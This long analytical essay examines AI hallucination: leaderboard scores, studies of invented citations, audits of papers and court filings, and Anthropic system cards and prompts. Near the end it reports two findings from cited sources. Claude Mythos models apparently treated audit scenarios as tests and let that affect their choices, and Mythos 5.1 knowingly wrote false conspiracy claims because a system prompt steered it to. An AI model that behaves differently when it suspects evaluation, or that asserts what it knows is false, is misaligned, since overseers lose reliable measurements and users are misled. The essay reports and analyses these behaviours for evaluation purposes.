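Jackson and colleagues reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%. Less than a year later, Google's models had the two lowest rates on version 1.1, and the most accurate Claude model's rate was 69%. The change of version can't explain a reversal that large.

OpenAI's models changed just as abruptly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The newer model must therefore have left many more questions unanswered or only partly answered, which suggests that OpenAI changed how readily its models guess. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly higher, at 59%, but the new questions could explain the increase.

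The amount of reasoning seems to matter less, at least among the highest settings. On version 1, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% at its second-highest setting and 68% at maximum.

Larger open models were generally more accurate on AA-Omniscience, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, which was also among the more cautious models in HalluLens, had a hallucination rate of 51% and a better net score than larger, newer Kimi models. So a model's caution can carry over from one set of questions to another, though it does not reliably carry over to the same company's next model.

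The leaderboard may itself have encouraged some of these changes. Kalai and colleagues had criticised influential benchmarks for giving no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis now builds its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, partly from AA-Omniscience, with accuracy counting for 10% of the total and the hallucination rate for 5%. With those weights, if a model has accuracy $c$ and hallucination rate $h$, one more guess with probability $p$ of being right raises its score when

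$$p>\frac{1}{2(1-c)+(1-h)}$$

For a model with the results of Claude Opus 5.5, a guess helps in this ranking only if it is more than about 84% likely to be right. For a model with the same hallucination rate but an accuracy of 20%, the threshold is about 48%. Developers of the most knowledgeable models therefore have the strongest reason to train them to decline to answer when unsure. It is not publicly known whether any of these developers trained a model with this ranking in mind.

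### Differences between domains

No model led in every domain at launch. By net score, Claude Opus 4.1 came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models had strengths too. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

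Model rankings therefore vary by domain, but they do not show which domains are hardest. Artificial Analysis colours its domain chart separately for each domain, with green for the best model and red for the worst. If every model scored 30 points lower in law than in health, the two columns could still have identical colours. The chart is consistent both with law being the riskiest domain for every model and with each model having a different weak spot.

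The net score also combines knowledge and caution into one number. Suppose a model gets 40% of health questions right and 40% wrong, and 10% of law questions right and 10% wrong. It abstains on the rest in both domains. Its net score is zero in both, but its error rate is four times as high in health. A user deciding which answers to double-check needs the error rate for each domain, not the model's rank.

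Even those error rates would be broken down by subject, not by the three kinds of question. A legal question, for example, can concern a famous statute or an obscure farm dispute.

### Different kinds of question in one score

Two more examples from the grader's instructions show the mixture. One asks which version of NumPy, a widely used programming library, first let a particular function accept an empty list. Any large model is familiar with NumPy, but the detail is rare, so this is in effect a familiar-name question. The other asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case, and is probably a long-tail question. The leaderboard combines results for such questions without labelling how popular the subject is or whether a model recognises it.

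The benchmark mostly lacks citation requests. Jackson and colleagues excluded questions about publication details and page numbers, except in fields such as law, where experts need to know specific sections and provisions. Some law questions, such as the one about the Privy Council, ask for the name of a case. But each has a single correct answer, whereas a user's request for three cases supporting an argument could have many. The benchmark also has no separate score for questions that ask a model to name a work.

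Ranking models is a different task from ranking questions. The table shows hypothetical error rates for two models on a test split evenly between familiar-name and long-tail questions.

| Model (invented figures) | Familiar-name questions | Long-tail questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 4% | 16% | 10% |

A leaderboard would correctly rank B as safer overall. But A is riskiest on details about familiar names and B on obscure subjects, so their users should be most careful with different questions. Someone who switched from A to B because of the overall score would get more wrong answers about obscure subjects. If A's two error rates were swapped, its overall score would stay the same, but both models would then be riskiest on obscure subjects.

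AA-Omniscience ranks models very consistently. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 and found a correlation of 0.991. But both sets have a similar mix of questions, so the agreement does not show that the ranking would hold for familiar-name questions alone.

Researchers could use the published questions to find out. Jackson and colleagues released 600 from version 1 and warned that these are too few for reliable results by domain. But if the questions could be sorted into, say, three equal groups by the popularity of the subject and the rarity of the detail, each group would have 200. That would be enough to measure an error rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points, and so to detect large differences between groups.

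### Summaries in Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that builds AI search tools, runs a leaderboard that measures a different kind of hallucination. Each model summarises a document, and the test checks the summary for claims that the document does not support. According to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, the 16 October 2025 update ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash second, behind Finix S1-32B, a specialised model from AntGroup with a rate of 0.6%.

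Those rates can't be compared with the much higher ones on AA-Omniscience because the tasks are too different. In a summarisation task, the document supplies the information that familiar-name, long-tail and closed-book citation questions are meant to test a model's memory for. A model could score perfectly when summarising an article about an obscure botanist, then invent the botanist's birthplace when a user asks about it without the article. It could also copy a reference correctly from the text without being able to name any real paper from memory.

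Vectara's test is closer to what an assistant does when it has found a relevant web page and has to report what is on it. Google's AI Overview made a mistake at this step when it misread a tourism website and named the wrong river. But a summary test doesn't measure whether an assistant would search at all or find the right page. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which have little factual knowledge but often decline to answer instead of guessing, may be good at deciding when to use a search tool.

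The two leaderboards also had different leaders in late 2025. Neither of Vectara's top two models was among the three Claude models with the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience a month later. This is only weak evidence that the rankings disagree, because a model can be missing from the top of a list if it fell just short or wasn't tested. A proper comparison would need scores on both tests for the same model versions at the same effort settings.

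## Requests for citations, from academic papers to court filings

The evidence on how well models handle citation requests comes from researchers who asked models for references, or collected references that people had already used, and looked them up. Neither AA-Omniscience nor Vectara's leaderboard measures this.

A reference can fail in four ways. The work may not exist. A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, but in *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that they could not find this article. The reference may give wrong details for a real work, such as the wrong volume number. The assistant may credit a real work to the wrong person, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked for a paper by Karpathy. Or the reference may be correct, but the source does not support the claim the assistant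 cites it for.

Researchers classify these failures differently. Those who check only whether a title exists would accept Haiku's answer about Karpathy, because the paper is real, but those who also require the authors to match could count it as an invention.

### Easy to imitate, hard to recall

References follow a strict template of names, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can fill this template with words that often occur together in a field, such as a well-known surname, a major conference and a few technical terms.

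Recalling a real reference is harder because much of it follows no pattern. A model might guess the journal from an article's subject, but it can't infer the article's first page number that way. Page numbers are arbitrary, like birthdays, and a single reference contains several such facts.

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) checked 2,736 references that ChatGPT gave in answers about orthopaedic treatment. The year was wrong in 7% of them, the authors in 16%, the pages in 27% and the article's number in PubMed, a medical database, in 37%. Titles were wrong in 31%, often because ChatGPT had shortened them or merged the titles of similar studies. These figures include trivial errors because the researchers counted any difference from the PubMed record.

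Models also repeat real references more consistently than invented ones. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) sent each request to ten models three times. Of the references that a model gave only once, 29% matched a real work, compared with 89% of those it gave at least twice. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in repeated answers to factual questions. A model can repeat a reference it has memorized, but when it fills in a template, the result tends to differ each time.

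### References from memory

Early versions of ChatGPT often invented references. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had two models write short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a set of nine hallucination tests, includes one in which 14 models were sent 1,780 requests for references that support a given claim. The claims were false or misleading, for instance that chloroquine can cure coronavirus, so the researchers counted declining as the right response. When a model answered, they looked up each title in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. The table shows five of the models. The last column, the product of the other two, is the average share of invented references if a declined request counts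 as zero.

| Model | Requests answered | Invented references, when it answered | Invented references, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48% | 33% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 56% | 41% |
| OLMo 7B | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Alpaca 7B | 3% | 72% | 2% |

Alpaca invented most of the references it gave, but it gave so few that a user would have received fewer fake ones from it than from GPT-4.

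These models are old, and few users ask for evidence that a false claim is true. The test also covers only citations to works that do not exist. Many of the real papers the models named probably did not support the false claims, but Ravichander and colleagues left studying that failure to future work.

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) varied the topic while keeping the type of request the same. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 references. Two covered major depressive disorder, which is well known and heavily studied, two covered binge eating disorder, which has had less attention, and two covered body dysmorphic disorder, which has had less still. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other dealt with digital treatments.

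| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Invented, both reviews | Real references without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% | 64% |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% | 60% |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% | 29% |

GPT-4o invented references almost five times as often for the two less familiar disorders as for depression. Asking for citations therefore did not in itself carry much risk of invented works. The risk rose when the subject was also less familiar, so the two kinds of risky question overlap.

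The details are less reliable because GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination of disorder and scope, and a second attempt could have turned out quite differently. GPT-4o did much worse on the specialised topic for binge eating disorder but slightly better for body dysmorphic disorder, which may be chance. Linardon and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o could search the web.

A reference could be invented even if its link worked. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, a permanent code that leads to an article online, for 33 of its 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

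In a much larger test, Naser found a similar difference between subjects. He asked ten models for references in four fields through their APIs, without search. In natural language processing and AI, which probably appear often in the models' training data, 27% of the references failed his check, compared with 50% in structural engineering. The failure rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

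Many of these failures were references to real works with some details wrong. Naser scored how closely each reference matched a database record and counted anything below 80 out of 100 as a hallucination. Of those hallucinations, 58% scored from 65 to 79. He had a model with web search check 75 references in that range, and 71 were genuine. Only 6% of the hallucinations bore no resemblance to any indexed work. With 65 as the threshold, Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate drops to 23% and GPT-5-mini's to 9%.

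Haiku 4.5 still ranked ninth of the ten models, which is surprising given its caution on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. It tended to decline short factual questions but apparently not requests for references. It gave Naser 6,834 references, almost twice as many as GPT-5-mini, which also declined most SimpleQA questions but was cautious with references too.

All ten models did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" references than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. His rates for the two wordings, 74% and 55%, are both above his overall rate of 42%, so only the direction of the difference is useful.

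Xu and colleagues had 13 models list references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. The researchers asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, which strongly pushed models to make up references when they could not recall enough suitable papers. That may be why GPT-5 did much worse here than GPT-5-mini did in Naser's test, where the two GPT-5 models gave fewer references than the others. However, the two studies also differed in subjects, models and methods of checking.

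Of the references that models dated to 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. The models wrote these dates themselves, so the increase is partly because they tend to give invented works a recent date.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) reports the test closest to an ordinary chat without search. On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi used the paid web apps of three companies with browsing switched off. They asked the models for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, and told them not to fabricate any.

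| Model | Completely invented | Real but inaccurate | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 23% | 27% |

The company's system prompt and an explicit instruction from the user did not stop the models from inventing references, although the demand for exactly ten references worked against that instruction. A missing DOI or PubMed number was some sign of trouble, since 54% of the invented references had neither, compared with 26% of the others.

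DeepSeek's models did comparatively well in all three of these 2026 tests, although DeepSeek R1 had answered most SimpleQA Verified questions incorrectly. Along with Haiku 4.5's results, this suggests that a model's record on short factual questions is a poor guide to the accuracy of its references. All three research teams asked for works on a topic, not by a named author, so their results don't show whether asking for works by famous authors is riskier than asking for works by obscure ones.

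### Published papers and court filings

Audits of published papers detect only the errors that authors, reviewers and editors missed, unlike controlled tests, which measure what models produce. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

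Even before ChatGPT existed, some references could not be matched because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues treated that rate as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, a server used mainly for social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

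Other audits found far lower numbers. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97 million references from PubMed Central and flagged 4,046 as fabricated. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* reports that an audit of half a million articles found just over 1,100 suspected fabrications. That is about 22 per 10,000 papers, close to the Topaz team's average of 16 for almost the same period.

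Even at the end of 2025, the Topaz team's rate works out to roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive that August. The Topaz team counted individual references whose titles were missing from four databases. Zhao and colleagues measured a statistical excess of unmatched references, which would also include those from any other cause that has grown since 2022. The audits show that invented references have become much more common, but their estimates of the rate differ widely.

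The two teams also give different reasons why the increase in invented references became steep only in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. The Topaz team points to the months journals take to publish a paper. Zhao and colleagues found the same delay on preprint servers, where papers appear much sooner, and suggest that AI search and research agents may have contributed to the increase. Neither team tested its explanation.

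Conference papers show the same trend. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences, and people reviewed every suspicious reference. They confirmed 603 untraceable references and 136 with seriously wrong details. The share of papers with at least one such reference averaged 0.9% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.6% in 2025. One untraceable reference came from a conference held before ChatGPT's release, so language models can't account for all of them.

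Some invented references should have been easy to catch. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies about 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences, and one of its examples is a reference whose preprint number contains only the letter X.

Zhao and colleagues also found that when nonexistent works were credited to real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers than the authors in comparable real references. This resembles Haiku's mistake about Karpathy. But the genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. Models may name famous researchers more often whether the reference is right or wrong, so the finding does not show that a request about a famous author is more likely to fail.

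Audits can't measure an assistant's failure rate, because nobody knows how many references people requested. A thousand invented references could come from 5,000 requested at a 20% failure rate, or from a million at 0.1%. Authors also remove some invented references before they submit a paper. And a reference list rarely shows which assistant helped write it or whether that assistant used search.

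The same problem affects the best-known record of invented court cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically a fake case. Charlotin explains that it does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. It therefore omits invented material that a lawyer removed before filing or that nobody noticed, and filings in which the assistant's citations were correct.

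Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the database's total as 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The software vendor Vaquill reported 2,184 on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The total tripled in less than ten months, but this could have happened even if assistants were inventing cases less often. More lawyers may have been using AI, judges and opponents may have been checking more closely, or Charlotin's coverage may have improved. Court decisions also don't always identify the assistant, so the totals can't show whether current products are safer than older ones.

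### References from assistants that search

An assistant with web search can copy a reference from a page instead of composing one, so it should at least invent fewer works. Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect when they turned on search, but they also told the models to reason step by step in those runs, so they didn't test search on its own.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash through their APIs with search switched on. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. Because the prompts already identified real papers, this mainly tested whether the models got the remaining details right.

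The models got 84% of the details right, but only 51% of the references were entirely correct. Errors clustered in the same references. A model that got the year wrong usually got the journal wrong too, often because it had found the wrong record. If the errors had been independent, fewer than a quarter of the references would have been entirely correct.

Most of the remaining details were missing rather than false. The models left out 10% of all details and invented 2%. Leaving a field blank is a form of abstention, and it is safer for the user than making up a page number.

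The models were still less accurate on obscure papers. They got 93% of details right for highly cited papers, 82% for rarely cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search. Memory can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for those published in 2025 to 35% for those published in 2026, although its training data ended before both. The researchers attribute this drop to search engines having indexed fewer of the newest papers. An assistant that searches may therefore make more errors on subjects that are hard to find online, as well as on those that were rare in its training data.

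API results may not match what users see. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API only partly reproduces the sources ChatGPT cites on the web, and that the two cite the same website more often than the same page.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the ChatGPT app itself in February and March 2026, with search available, but they did not record when ChatGPT used it. Five people each asked 70 questions based on clinical guidelines and requested references. The table compares their results with those of Seifi and Seyfi, who had search switched off, and with Rao and Callison-Burch's figure for GPT-5.

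| System | Search | Task | Invented works | Fully correct references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | Off | Find recent papers on a topic | 27% | 31% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Available | Support a treatment recommendation | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5, API | On | Complete the reference for a named paper | Not tested | 46% |

Invented works were much rarer with search available, and the 7% is probably too high, because Bernstein and colleagues counted any study missing from PubMed as invented. But the tests used different questions and model versions, and Seifi and Seyfi asked only for recent papers, which are harder, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to search. About half of the references still contained an error when the model could search. In the ChatGPT app, only 28 of 350 answers had no errors in any reference.

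Some errors occur because the model still writes out the reference itself. When Rao and Callison-Burch added a second step, in which the model corrected its reference against an official record, the share of fully correct references rose from 51% to 78%.

Search tools have also credited real articles to the wrong source. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from 200 news articles, asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

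DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, some of them in answers that named the right article but made up its address. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, which could explain a failure to find an article but not a confident wrong answer. The Tow Center ran each query once, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so the percentages no longer apply to current products.

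Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes hallucination rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues.

None of these checks on bibliographic details detects a correct reference that doesn't support the claim. Bernstein and colleagues therefore describe their 49% as an upper limit on the share of references that were reliable. Correct answers can also come with bad references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 scored above the average for senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, but that a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, including some that accompanied correct answers.

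*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) directly measures how often sources support the claims that cite them, using a small model that writes reports from sources it retrieves. The sources supported 45% of these claims when the model saw 400 characters of each source, and 58% when it saw 1,500. The figure was also 58% when the researchers supplied the correct sources, so finding the right document did not solve the problem. Larger assistants may do better, but they also have to read a source correctly after finding it.

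Search therefore probably makes invented works less common, but wrong details, wrong attributions and unsupported claims seem to remain. This makes checking harder for the user, because looking up the title usually exposes an invented article, but finding an unsupported claim means reading the source.

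## Safety training and system prompts in Claude and other assistants

Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most short factual questions but gave thousands of references, many of them faulty. Possible causes of its caution on the factual questions include its training to abstain, its training to refuse harmful requests, the system prompt, and the filters around the model.

### Training to abstain and training to refuse

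*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline some questions. Researchers had Llama 3 write factual questions about passages from the pretraining data. The model then answered each question several times without access to the source passage, and a second run of Llama 3 compared the answers with that passage. If the answers were consistently specific and wrong, the researchers trained the model to decline that question.

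This method depends on what the model gets wrong, not on how famous the subject is, so in principle it can teach a model to decline a question about a film star's first landlord as readily as one about an unknown village. It may be one reason why the Llama 3.1 models declined so many questions in HalluLens. But Llama 3.3 70B declined far fewer than Llama 3.1 70B, so a developer can make a model decline less often through later training.

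Training a model to refuse harmful requests has a different purpose from training it to admit when it doesn't know something, because the model may know the answer to a harmful request. The two kinds of refusal can look alike in test results. In HalluLens, for example, Gemma 2 never treated an invented medicine as real, because it declined to discuss any medicine.

A developer's report on refusals is therefore of little use for judging hallucination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, describes the model as rarely refusing harmless requests. Yet the model gave a wrong answer to half of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not get right. A model has no reason to refuse a harmless question about an obscure botanist, but it can easily make something up when it answers.

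Filters can also change which model answers. Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a request, an older model replies instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. In early testing, the filters blocked about 40% fewer biology requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

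A biologist who asks Fable about a little-studied enzyme may get an answer from Opus 5, which has its own knowledge gaps and tendency to guess. Loosening the filter that redirects such questions could change the answer even if both models stayed the same. Anthropic has tested Fable 5.1 with its filters and replacement models switched on, and reports minor regressions on several measures of behaviour. It discusses these regressions in terms of misuse and alignment, so they don't show whether the replacement models also made more factual errors.

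### Closed-book answers from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, which the model had to answer from memory. This means that right answers exceeded wrong ones by 57 percentage points. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, though the difference was within the margin of error, and every other Claude model scored lower. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

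Mythos 5 was probably not very cautious to begin with. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience but ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. The next version answered even more readily.

Since the net score barely changed, the extra wrong answers must have roughly matched the extra right ones. The newer model would therefore score worse than the older one under any rule that deducts more than a point for a wrong answer. Someone checking a contract might prefer the older model, although the newer one might suit someone brainstorming quiz questions.

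The near balance also hints at which questions Mythos 5.1 had started to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it got only about 9% of the additional questions right. If Mythos 5.1 knew no more than Mythos 5, it got about half of its additional questions right, which would suggest that it partly knew the subjects. However, it may have learned more facts. Anthropic divides the results into right, wrong and abstained, and does not sort the questions by how well known the subject is.

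The net score does put a ceiling on the errors. If $A$ is the share of questions on which the model abstained, the share it got wrong is

$$W=\frac{1-A-0.57}{2}$$

Mythos 5.1 would have been wrong on 21.5% of the questions with no abstentions, and on 16.5% with 10% abstentions. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 on the full benchmark, it was wrong on about 24%, which is more than the 21.5% maximum for Mythos. The public questions may be easier than the full set, or some of them may have been in the model's training data. The two testers may also have used different settings, and Fable has stricter filters. Scores from system cards and the leaderboard therefore shouldn't go in the same ranking.

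### "Hallucinates less"

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports that the model hallucinates less than earlier ones, even though it gave more wrong answers. The two results come from different tests. Anthropic measured the drop in hallucination with an automated audit, in which two other AI models each worked through about 2,100 scenarios with Mythos 5.1. The clear improvement was in input hallucination, Anthropic's term for when a model misrepresents a file, a tool's output or something the user said earlier.

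A model can improve at that while inventing more from memory, as with the summaries in Vectara's test. Short accounts of test results tend to leave out this difference. In its summary of the tests on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6, but doesn't specify in that sentence which kind it means.

The audit's results may also be too favourable if the models behave better when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. These percentages come from the audit's long scenarios,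 so they may not apply to one-line factual questions. But a bare question about a 1963 farm dispute looks more like a test question than most of what people type into a chat app, and a model that treated it as a test could become either more careful or more willing to guess.

### Questions with a false premise

Some questions assume something false. One example is "What did Marie Curie say in her speech to the United Nations?", since she died in 1934 and the UN was founded in 1945. A model should point out the mistake instead of inventing a speech.

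Anthropic also tests whether its models reject false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview did so in 80.0% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 76.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 56.7%. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these rates can't be compared with those in its earlier system cards.

Haiku 4.5 was cautious on short factual questions, but it was well behind the two larger models and failed to challenge more than four in ten false premises. Someone who had seen it repeatedly decline factual questions would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been misled as soon as they asked for a reading list or got a fact wrong in their own question.

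There are at least two possible explanations. A small model has less factual knowledge, so it may fail to detect the false premise. It may also have learned to abstain mainly when users ask directly for a fact it lacks. A false premise would hide that gap because the question seems to be about what Curie said, not whether she spoke. The second explanation would also fit the results on references, since a user who requests ten papers on a topic isn't asking for any particular fact. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and testing them would require asking Haiku 4.5 about the same facts in all three forms.

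The Curie question also resembles a familiar-name question. The model recognises her name, and if recognition suppresses its default of declining, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model is more likely to answer. If the false premise were about an invented person, the unfamiliar name would be another sign that something was wrong.

### The warnings in Claude's app prompts

Anthropic used warnings about obscure subjects and citations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The July 2024 app prompt for Sonnet required the model to end any answer about a very obscure person, object or topic with a reminder that it might hallucinate. When it cited articles, papers or books, it had to add that it could not search a database and that users should double-check the citations.

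Neither instruction required the model to abstain. The warnings would have helped users decide what to check, but might not have changed the error rate. The later instruction to avoid citing particular works on niche topics did call for a form of abstention, and could have prevented invented references.

The warning about obscure subjects would probably not have covered Karpathy. It also depends on the model to identify which subjects are obscure. If the model uses the same familiarity signal that already makes it decline some questions, the warning will mostly appear where the model was already cautious. A prompt like this could make long-tail questions safer and leave questions about familiar names as the main source of errors without a warning, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

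Anthropic kept both instructions in the February 2025 prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not in the May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In March 2025 it had started adding web search to the apps, which made the sentence about having no database out of date. Better training might be another reason. The change shows what Anthropic wanted its apps to do, but not whether users then received more false answers. Measuring that would require testing the same model on the same questions under both prompts.

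The rule on children's medicine in the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 is narrower. It covers a detail because of the harm an error would do, and it applies to the best-known painkiller as much as to a rare one.

App prompts have also become very long. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* links to a copy of the Fable 5.2 prompt that runs to 950,000 characters. The copy comes from a user known as Pliny, not from Anthropic, and a text of that length probably includes tool descriptions as well as behavioural instructions. That much text very likely sometimes affects whether a model answers or abstains, but it could make either more likely.

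### Short answers and confident users

An instruction that has nothing to do with facts can also make a model less accurate. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025), the French AI-testing company Giskard reported that most of the models it tested on its Phare benchmark became less reliable when instructed to answer briefly. In the worst case, resistance to hallucination fell by 20%.

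According to Giskard, this happens because correcting a mistake takes space. A model that has to describe Curie's UN speech in one sentence has no room to explain the dates, so it can either invent a speech or flatly reject the question, which may seem unhelpful. Developers often ask for short answers to save money and time, so this instruction is probably far more common in real products than one about hallucination.

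The models Giskard tested were also up to 15% worse at correcting a false claim when the user sounded certain of it ("I'm 100% sure that...") than when the user had only heard it somewhere. Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models were less affected, which suggests that training can reduce the problem. The tested models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the finding that such small changes in wording had any effect.

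Other experiments suggest that telling a model to guess works more reliably than telling it to be careful. In the runs on SimpleQA questions, telling a model to guess worked almost every time. Two small models expressed uncertainty more often when invited to say "I don't know", but GPT-5.3 still invented references after Seifi and Seyfi had told it not to.

None of these studies changed only the system prompt and compared the effect on familiar-name questions, long-tail questions and citation requests. Giskard varied the instructions but did not sort its questions into these types. Seifi and Seyfi asked only for references. Wang and colleagues tried approximations of company prompts, which made little difference to benchmark scores, but an average could hide fewer errors on one kind of question and more on another.

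Anyone with API access could easily run the experiment. They could put a few hundred questions of each kind to one model, first with no system prompt, then with Anthropic's 2024 warnings, and then with an instruction to be brief. Each time, they would count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They would also have to record which wrong answers came with a warning, because otherwise the 2024 wording might appear to have no effect.

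### False statements the model knows to be false

A system prompt can also lead a model to make false statements about things it knows. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, measures how often this happens. Testers first find out what a model believes about a claim, then pressure it to assert the opposite, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model does not contradict its belief.

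*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports April 2026 honesty rates of 95.4% for Mythos Preview and 90.3% and 89.1% for two other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 later did worse than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traces the drop to system prompts. The model was more willing to write in support of a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing or pyramids built by aliens, when the system prompt steered it towards one. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false but complied because of the prompt and because it considered the request low in harm.

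This model had the fact but wrote something else because of an instruction, whereas a hallucinating model lacks the fact or fails to recall it. Someone who checked the reply only against an answer key would miss this difference and count both as the same kind of error. Training the model to abstain when unsure would not help, because it wasn't unsure.

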